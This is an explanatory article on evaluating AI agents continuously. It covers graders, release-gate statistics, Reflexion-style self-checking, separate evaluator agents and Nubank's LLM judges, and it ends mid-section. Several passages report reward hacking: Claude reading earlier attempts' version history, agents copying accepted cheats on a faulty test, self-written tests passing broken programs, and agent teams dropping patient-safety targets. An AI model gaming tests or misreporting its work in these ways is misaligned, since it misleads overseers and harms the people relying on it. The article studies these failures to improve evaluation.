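# Continuous Evaluation and Feedback Loops in AI Agents

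## What continuous evaluation of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare reports. Continuous evaluation means scoring an agent while it works, each time its developers change it, and throughout its live use, instead of only once before release. A feedback loop uses these scores to change the agent, often along with its users' corrections, ratings and behaviour. In some loops, engineers read the results and rewrite the agent's instructions, while in others a program makes the change without anyone reading the results.

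### From a request to a graded trace

A customer might write angrily to an online shop's AI support agent that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her 60 dollars back. The code around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model her message along with standing instructions (for example, that refunds up to 100 dollars need no approval), a list of tools, and notes from any earlier conversation. The model responds with an action, in this case verifying the customer's identity. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model responds with the next action. This continues until the agent has looked up the refund policy, issued the refund and written a reply. The full record of the run, with every step, tool call and output, is called the trace.

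A grader is anything that scores the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses programs and language models to grade a refund much like this one, and describes human graders as a third kind. A program can confirm that the refund went through, that it was no more than 100 dollars and that the conversation took at most ten turns. Such checks are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they will fail a good run that takes an unexpected form. A language model that grades from written criteria, known as an LLM judge, can assess whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Its verdicts on the same run vary somewhat, so teams have to calibrate it against human graders. Human experts provide the standard for the other two kinds of grader, but they are slow and expensive.

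A grader that checks only the transcript can pass an agent that writes "your refund is on its way" when the payment system has no refund. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The guide also advises against requiring a fixed order of steps. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Graders can also be faulty. The same model initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

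### Why one test before release is not enough

Conventional software testing assumes that the same input gives the same output. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents break this assumption because the underlying model is probabilistic, so two runs of the same task can differ. Evaluators therefore measure both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that handles a given refund correctly 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@3 may be the relevant measure for a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts, but pass^3 is the relevant one for a shop, since every customer expects to be served properly.

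The agent or its surroundings also change. Model providers replace their models, and a better model does not always make a better agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They found that prompts and harnesses become so fitted to one model's behavior that a newer model can break them, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. Changing only the harness can affect results just as much. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 tasks from seven companies. It scored 64.41 out of 100 in one commercial coding harness, Claude Code, and 53.45 in another, Codex. A score therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested, and is out of date once either changes.

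The ride-hailing company Lyft tested a support agent on simulated customers who were polite, patient and detailed, according to 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, a set of notes from a 2026 industry conference. Real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words, and the agent did poorly with them. Lyft then trained a model on riders' own words to simulate customers in its tests. This account is second-hand, but such failures seem to be common. In a VentureBeat survey of June 2026, republished by Machine Learning Times, half of the organisations surveyed had in the past year released an agent or language-model feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed with customers.

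### Three places where evaluation can run

Evaluation during a task happens before the answer goes out. In the shop, a program could stop any refund above the limit, or an LLM judge could score the draft reply and send it back for another attempt. The result arrives within seconds or minutes and can change only the current answer, so the agent stays the same for the next customer. Seven of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use LLM judges on live runs. Typically, the judge rates its confidence in every final response. Responses above a set threshold go through, and the rest go to a human expert. Experts also check a sample of the high-confidence responses, for example 5%.

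Between versions, developers use offline evaluation, scoring the agent on a prepared set of tasks away from real users. The tasks can run on every change to the code, with results in minutes or hours depending on how long they take. A team that dislikes the results can edit the agent's instructions or harness and try again. The version now in place is called the incumbent, and the changed version is the candidate. Many teams add a release gate, a rule that lets a candidate through only if its results meet a condition. The shop might require that the candidate pass at least as many refund tasks as the incumbent and never exceed the 100-dollar limit.

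The second half of that rule guards against a regression, a loss of quality on something the agent previously did well. For example, developers might reword the instructions to make the agent warmer, and it stops asking for order numbers. Anthropic recommends keeping one suite of tasks that the agent mostly fails, to give developers something to work towards, and a separate suite of tasks that it should pass nearly 100% of the time, to warn them when something has broken. Tasks can move from the first suite to the second once the agent passes them reliably.

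Tuning an agent against a test also makes the test less reliable. If the shop's engineers rewrite the instructions until the agent handles 50 known complaints, its score on those 50 is no longer a reliable measure of how it will handle new ones. So they set aside other complaints, called held-out tasks, and use them only to measure the change, not to produce or choose it.

Online evaluation scores the agent on real use as it happens, but how soon results arrive varies widely. A broken tool shows up in the error logs within minutes. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the outcomes, takes days or weeks. For example, the shop could give half its customers the reworded agent and count how many in each group write in again about the same order. Feedback comes later still for the insurance agents in interviews by Pan and colleagues, where the true signal comes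 only from financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) divide continuous evaluation into four levels, from lowest to highest: a single model or tool call, one turn of conversation, a whole conversation, and a user's interactions with the agent over time. At higher levels, evidence is scarcer and arrives later, but it shows more directly whether the user benefited. In the business-analysis agent that they operate, failures affected 3.6% of turns, 5.6% of conversations and 10.3% of users. The higher levels also provide evidence that the lower ones cannot. For example, when users returned after a failed conversation, the next conversation repeated the old request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. Users who give up without complaining leave no such evidence, and Ren and Ahn warn against counting their silence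 as satisfaction.

Engineers can use live results to change any part of the agent. They turn failures into new offline tasks, revise the instructions or repair the harness. They can also use the results to train the model, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the harness are usually quick and easy to reverse, while changes to the weights take longer to make and are lasting. The paper is about self-improvement loops, in which an AI system itself proposes changes, tests them and keeps some.

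Training needs a reward signal, a number that the model learns to increase. Any such number can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. If the shop rewards closed tickets, the agent may learn to close tickets without solving the problems. Reward hacking can also happen in a test that involves no training. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts at the task.

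### Telling a better version from a lucky one

Every release gate compares two scores, and small differences between them are hard to interpret. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) remark that developers new to the work often run a large benchmark, see the total move by a few points and have no idea why. Sometimes the change is just random variation.

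Suppose the shop's incumbent passes 70 of 100 tasks and the candidate passes 75 of another 100, both sets being random samples from the same large stock of customer requests. A different sample would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error describes the typical size of that wobble. For a pass rate p measured on n independent tasks it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For the incumbent this gives √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and for the candidate √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), about 4.3. The standard error of the gap combines both and is √(4.6² + 4.3²), or about 6.3 points, which is more than the observed gap of 5 points. Two equally good versions would differ by at least 5 points more than 40% of the time, so the gap could easily be chance. The shop would need more than 600 tasks for each version before a true 5-point gap was twice its standard error. This matters less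 early in development. Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, on the grounds that early changes tend to have large effects. With 30 tasks and a 70% pass rate, the standard error is about 8 points, so a test of that size can detect only large effects.

Running both versions on the same tasks is a cheaper remedy. Some requests are hard for any agent, and with separate samples one version may draw more of them. With shared tasks that source of luck disappears, and so do all the tasks on which the two versions agree. Only the disagreements count. If the candidate gains g tasks that the incumbent failed and loses l tasks that it passed, the standard error of the gap is √( g + l − (g − l)²/n ) / n. The same move from 70 to 75 passes out of 100 can then mean quite different things:

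| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Standard error of the 5-point gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 points | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.3 points | 23% |
| 20 | 15 | 5.9 points | 50% |

The last column assumes that each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version. Pairing helps a lot when a small edit leaves most results unchanged, but hardly at all when the candidate behaves differently on every task. It also does not remove the variation between runs of the same agent on the same task. Repeated runs reduce that variation, but running 100 tasks five times provides less information than running 500 different tasks once, because a hard task stays hard on every attempt.

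Chance differences are even easier to mistake for real ones in live data. Ren and Ahn tested a release gate by splitting the users of a single, unchanged agent into two random halves, 4,000 times over, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because turns from the same user resemble each other and a few heavy users can shift a rate. Grouping the data by user and recalibrating the thresholds reduced that figure to 4.5%, but also made the gate less sensitive. The agent failed on 3.6% of turns, and the failure rate would have had to rise by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling, for the corrected gate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers have since built formal acceptance tests for deciding when a candidate's gain is real, but any test is limited by how much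 information the data contain.

### How common these practices are

Most organisations with agents monitor them, but considerably fewer evaluate them. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025. Among those with agents in production, 94% had tools that record what the agent does, but only 44.8% ran online evaluations and 22.8% did no evaluation at all. Across all respondents, 52.4% ran offline evaluations. LangChain sells evaluation tools and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so the survey may well make monitoring and evaluation look more common than they are.

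Teams in other samples appear less advanced. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of tasks with known answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Building such a set is slow. One team spent months on its first 40 or so scenarios and another six months getting to about 100, the number that gave the imagined shop a standard error of more than 4 points. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies from a startup accelerator around the turn of 2026. Only 11.1% had structured test sets with automated grading, 22.2% fed A/B results back into the product, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for quality. After changing a model or a prompt, 63% had low confidence that the new version was better. The gap between LangChain's 52% and this 11.1% probably reflects what each survey counted as much as whom it asked. A folder of examples that someone checks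 by hand could count as an offline evaluation in LangChain's survey, but not as a structured test set with automated grading in Lu's.

People remain the most common graders. In the survey part of Pan and colleagues' study, 74% of respondents with deployed agents used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used coded rules, though only 31 people answered that question. In LangChain's much larger sample, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges.

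Figures from the second half of 2026 do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of IT professionals in which 62% use agents to diagnose outages and 56% cannot measure the quality of the output. Willingness to let automated gates decide alone may also be shrinking. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's August survey, in which 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let some changes go live on automated evaluation results without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who answered each month could explain part of the 19-point fall.

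*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who build products on language models, found that some teams collected evaluation data but could not use it to improve their products. They could see that an answer was bad, but not whether the fault lay in the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model itself, each of which needs a different fix.

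## Checking work during a task: Reflexion and later self-checking agents

In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the agent diagnoses its own bad answers. It writes down what went wrong and tries again before the task ends. The model's weights don't change.

### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often as just pass or fail. After a failure, a language model reads the trace and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness keeps the last one to three reflections in memory and adds them to the actor's prompt for a fresh attempt. The loop ends when an attempt passes or the tries run out.

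In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from the first desk, went to a second desk, tried to use a lamp that wasn't there, and failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have started with the lamp. The next attempt took three actions. One very crude version of the evaluator for these household tasks declared failure if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. Overall, Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 percentage points over an agent that restarted without reflections.

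A rule like that cannot be used to check whether a program is correct, so for coding tasks the agent evaluated its work with unit tests it wrote itself. Before programming, it wrote up to six tests, each of which ran the program on one input and compared the result with an expected output. The harness ran the tests, and if any failed, the agent reflected on the failure and rewrote the program.

### Two coding benchmarks, opposite results

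HumanEval and MBPP are sets of small Python problems, each with a written description of what the program should do. OpenAI's GPT-4 alone solved 80.1% of the problems in each set. With Reflexion, it solved 91.0% of HumanEval but only 77.1% of MBPP.

The self-written tests explain much of the difference. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Because the loop stops at the first pass, the agent submitted those wrong programs as finished. Many of the programs that failed the tests were correct (40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP), so the agent often tried to repair working programs. Shinn and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since the agent may realise that the test is at fault and leave the program alone.

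Reflexion also tested the loop with parts removed, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the agent solved 60%, and with reflection but no tests, it solved 52%. Each 8-point difference is only four programs and could easily be luck. Still, the drop to 52% is plausibly because the agent had no way to know when to stop without tests, and went on editing correct programs.

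### What a checker is worth

Suppose an agent is right on half its attempts and retries until its checker passes one. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are right and 50 are wrong. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones lets through 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 45 out of 55 accepted answers are right, or 82%. If it passes 50% of wrong answers, it lets through 25 of them alongside the 45, and accuracy drops to 64%. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass,

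final accuracy = p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b )

| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Final accuracy | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 82% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

For a given p, accuracy depends only on the ratio of a to b. Halving both pass rates leaves accuracy at 82% but doubles the number of attempts. When the checker passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the extra attempts don't improve accuracy.

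Allowing more retries does not raise accuracy above 82%, because only 82% of the answers the checker accepts are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar limit for every checker that sometimes passes a wrong answer. The limit is lower for harder tasks. If the agent is right on only one attempt in ten, only 33% of the answers accepted by the checker in the table's top row are correct.

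By this arithmetic, Reflexion's tests on MBPP did little to separate right programs from wrong ones. GPT-4's programs were right 80% of the time without tests, and about 84% of those that passed the tests were right. That would mean right programs passed only about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones. On HumanEval the ratio is about 17. Both ratios are rough, since they treat Reflexion's rewrites as fresh attempts of the same quality as the first.

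### Correcting reasoning without outside information

Running a program gives the agent new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their answers without any. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school mathematics, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy, measured on samples of 200 questions, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% in mathematics and from 82.0% to 80.0% in everyday knowledge. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, but when it made a change, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

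Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the answer key, which the harness used to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions, but random guessing after the model's first answer would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so a program that picked at random among the untried ones, and stopped when it hit the right one, would have reached about 88% after two more tries. The criticism applies to Reflexion's results on questions about Wikipedia articles, where the harness compared each attempt with the correct answer, but not to its coding results, where the agent had only its own tests.

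Those models are now old. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to revise their answers, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites two such methods, SCoRe and S²R. Reasoning models also check their work before they answer, which may leave less for a separate review to find. The measured benefit of a separate review is still small. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models on command-line tasks. Self-revision without supplied tests added 1.1 points on average, while sampling several attempts and letting the model choose among them added 4.1. Self-revision also made GPT-5.4 slightly worse.

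Self-review may even become less useful as models get stronger. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that stronger models are worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar result by Li, in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. One explanation is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are deeper, and it repeats them when it checks. But *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit of self-review depends on the task. A model can plausibly check whether a text meets an explicit requirement even when it cannot check its own chain of reasoning.

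### When the agent also rewrites its tests

Reflexion discards its tests after each problem. An agent that improves the same program over many rounds can keep its tests and also change them. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let seven models do this with Atari video games. Each model started with a weak game-playing program and a set of tests, and revised both over ten rounds. Guo and colleagues evaluated the programs separately in hidden games with slightly different dynamics. For example, the game might repeat the previous action.

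In all 35 combinations of model and game, the agent's program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own final tests, but fifteen of the 35 programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, got full marks on the agent's tests but scored zero in the hidden games, where random play scores 68.

This can happen without cheating. An agent that misunderstands a game can build the same misunderstanding into its program and its tests, so the program passes. It can also replace a good program with a worse one that still passes. In one run of the brick-breaking game Breakout, the hidden score climbed to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately. One allowed only test edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required each new program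 to beat a trivial one. With either rule, four of the six models in this comparison ended with lower scores than with no rule.

There is a mathematical limit behind this. Take any gate that decides only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently the evidence looks in the two cases. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so it needs evidence with a TV of at least 0.7. If the agent's tests look much the same whether the program got better or worse, stricter reading of those tests cannot help.

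The remedy is to add outside evidence. The harness plays the old and new programs in a set of hidden games. If the new program does clearly worse, the harness rejects it and restores the previous program and tests. The agent sees only whether the change was accepted. On Breakout, all six models ended with better programs than they did without this check, and Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference of 30.5. Hiding the audit scores seems to help, since five of the six models did worse when the harness revealed them after a rejection. However, each figure rests on three runs that often varied a lot.

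It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the hidden games themselves. In a smaller comparison of four models, where every method could propose the same number of changes, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden check. But a gate that used only the agent's own tests and restored the old state after a rejection reached 13.9. In that comparison, being able to restore the old state accounted for most of the improvement. The hidden check can also accept a worse program. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

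### A separate evaluator agent

Websites and music editors have no built-in score like that of an Atari game. For such work, Anthropic built a harness in which one agent writes the software and another evaluates it. Anthropic separated the two roles because Claude tended to give its own work high marks even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described the results in March 2026.

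A third agent, the planner, first expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then builds one feature at a time. Before each feature, it agrees with the evaluator on what would count as finished. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and also tests the database behind it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a list of faults and must try again.

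Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking each for a program to design retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness's program produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, with some rough physics and a wall too high to jump. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. Nextpoint's *Article Review*, a summary of commentary on the experiment, gives the figures as $200 for the harness and $9 for the single agent.

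The comparison covers only one request, and the harness's designer judged the results. The harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed. Twenty-two attempts by the single agent would have cost about as much as the harness's run, and one of them might have worked.

The evaluator was also poor at first. It would find a real fault, reason that the fault was minor and approve the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work, but the evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

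When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature checks and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Building a browser-based music editor then took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in a second round, that the record button did not record anything. For simpler parts of the work, which the new model already handled reliably, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. Whether an evaluator is worth its cost therefore depends on the model and the kind of task.

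### Checking by fellow agents

Anthropic's evaluator could try out the whole application, but an agent in a larger team may see only its own piece. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so each program had to sacrifice some safety or some savings.

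Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two less capable models. Review within the team did not reliably help, whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or a manager reviewed everything. Srinivasan and colleagues then repeated all three setups with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, which did not reliably help either.

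To find out why, they had a language model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap, though this is a correlation, and the model had access to each run's outcome. The result is still consistent with the most reliable remedy, which was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file.

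The results for one task are a poor guide to the results for another. When the teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The three behaviors also explained the gaps less well on this task.

Agents in a team also see whether their teammates' work passed a check, and this can change what they do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams saw a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94%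 cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the checker arithmetic above, a wrong answer that passes counts as one error, but here it also makes later answers worse. Catching the cheat afterwards only partly fixed this. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Perhaps the label acts as permission, but the record also shows agents a program that passes a test they could not pass honestly, and such a program would be tempting to copy whatever its label.

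Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than GPT-5.5. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

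Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

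## Testing each version before release: Nubank's customer-support agents

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has AI agents that answer customers' questions about cards, debts and credit limits. In Reflexion, a check determined whether the agent could submit an answer, while Nubank uses LLM judges to help decide whether to release a new version of an agent to customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes Nubank's process and reports results for five agents.

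### The fast loop and the slow loop

The card-delivery agent helps customers who want to know where their card is. It can look up a customer's profile, check the delivery status and order a replacement. Its prompt has separate parts for general instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and notes on the current conversation, and the bank keeps a version history for each part. The routines are adapted from procedures for human staff. For a missing card, the agent retrieves the tracking data, asks questions that depend on the type of address (such as whether the building has a concierge) and offers a replacement if nothing else works.

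In the fast loop, LLM judges grade a candidate version on real or simulated conversations. If a judge flags a failure, such as a missing address check, the team finds the part of the prompt responsible, edits it and runs the judges again. A candidate moves on only if its results are at least as good as the current version's. After a switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, for example, the team added an explicit instruction to look up the customer's data before answering, because GPT-5 didn't do this without one, as GPT-4.1 had.

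Gupta and colleagues argue that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Skipping the full retest saves time but can miss regressions, because the model processes all the parts together and an edit to one can change how it follows another.

The slow loop uses live results, mainly customer satisfaction and the self-service rate (the share of requests resolved without a human). If satisfaction is low in one group of customers, or the agent transfers more conversations to staff, the team makes larger changes, such as new routines or redesigned tools.

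### Calibrating a judge

Calibrating a judge means adjusting its verdicts to match those of people who know the work, then measuring how closely they match. Nubank built five judges for the card-delivery agent, each for one kind of failure, using between 90 and 888 conversations per judge. Three operations analysts labeled every conversation as a pass or a fail and explained why, and the team treated the majority vote as the correct answer. The team used 40% of the conversations to improve the judge's instructions, 30% to choose among versions of them, and the remaining 30% only for the final test.

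A program called GEPA rewrote the prompts. It starts with a simple prompt and repeatedly tries to improve it (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA*). In each round, it runs one prompt on a small batch of examples, three in Nubank's case. A second language model uses the outputs, the scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and scores it on the whole validation set. The next round can start from the best prompt overall or from one that does best on particular examples, so instructions that solve a few unusual cases can carry over into later prompts. GEPA finally returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

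At Nubank, GPT-5.1 rewrote the instructions for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, using the analysts' explanations as feedback. The instructions for the judge that checks whether the agent collected a delivery address grew from about 12 lines to about 80. The original judge had failed agents for not collecting an address even when nobody needed a new card or the customer had simply confirmed the address on file. Under the new instructions, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a replacement, whether a physical card will be sent and whether it is going to the address on file. It considers how the agent collected the address only after those checks.

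| What the judge checks | Labeled conversations | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | Accuracy with starter instructions | Accuracy after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

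GEPA improved all four judges, but the one for delivery data still gets more than a quarter of its verdicts wrong. Gupta and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the fifth judge, which checks whether the agent fully resolved the request.

### What 24 out of 27 can show

The address judge has the highest accuracy, but the weakest evidence behind it. The judge was tested on 27 conversations (30% of 90), so 88.9% means 24 correct verdicts. Gupta and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.00 because the judge got the same score in all five runs on these conversations. The interval therefore shows how consistent the judge is across repeated runs, not how accurate it would be on other conversations. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends stating which kind of randomness an interval reflects.

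The usual standard-error formula works badly here. It gives a range of 77% to 101%, which is impossible at the top. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually too narrow for small test sets, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 24/27, n = 27 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 72% to 96%. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 21 out of 27, or 78%, which is within that range. Comparing the two methods on the same conversations doesn't establish that the judge is better either. Even if the judge gained three correct verdicts and lost none, two equally good graders would produce a split that favorable one time in eight.

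Accuracy also doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. A judge with 88.9% accuracy made three errors on the 27 conversations, and all three could have been among the six with the rarer label. If that label is "fail", the judge might have caught only half of the failures.

The larger test sets give more precise estimates. The reissue judge was tested on about 266 conversations, and its Wilson interval is roughly 77% to 86%, compared with a reported interval of plus or minus 0.09 points.

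### How judge errors affect a comparison

A release gate compares two versions, so it can tolerate some errors. As in the checker arithmetic for Reflexion, let a be the share of good conversations that the judge passes and b the share of bad ones. If a share p of an agent's conversations are good, then

measured pass rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If a and b are the same for both versions, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by a − b. Suppose the delivery-data judge is right 73% of the time on good and bad conversations alike. Then a − b is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and a true gain of 10 points is measured as a smaller but still positive gain of 4.6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* recovers the true rate by subtracting b from the measured rate and dividing the result by a − b.

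This fails if the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other. Schultzberg (2026) gives an example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* in which a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 5% of bad answers from either version, but it passes 90% of the old version's good answers and only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is different. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, and a larger test would make this wrong result look more certain.

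These differences can be large. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Nubank's switch to GPT-5 could plausibly have had such an effect, since the new version wrote longer replies. To correct for this, people need to label a sample from each version. Gupta and colleagues report one accuracy figure per judge, not one per version of the agent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against ever running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting the scores with a small set of human labels.

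### Agreement between judges

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether different models would reach the same verdicts from the same instructions. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

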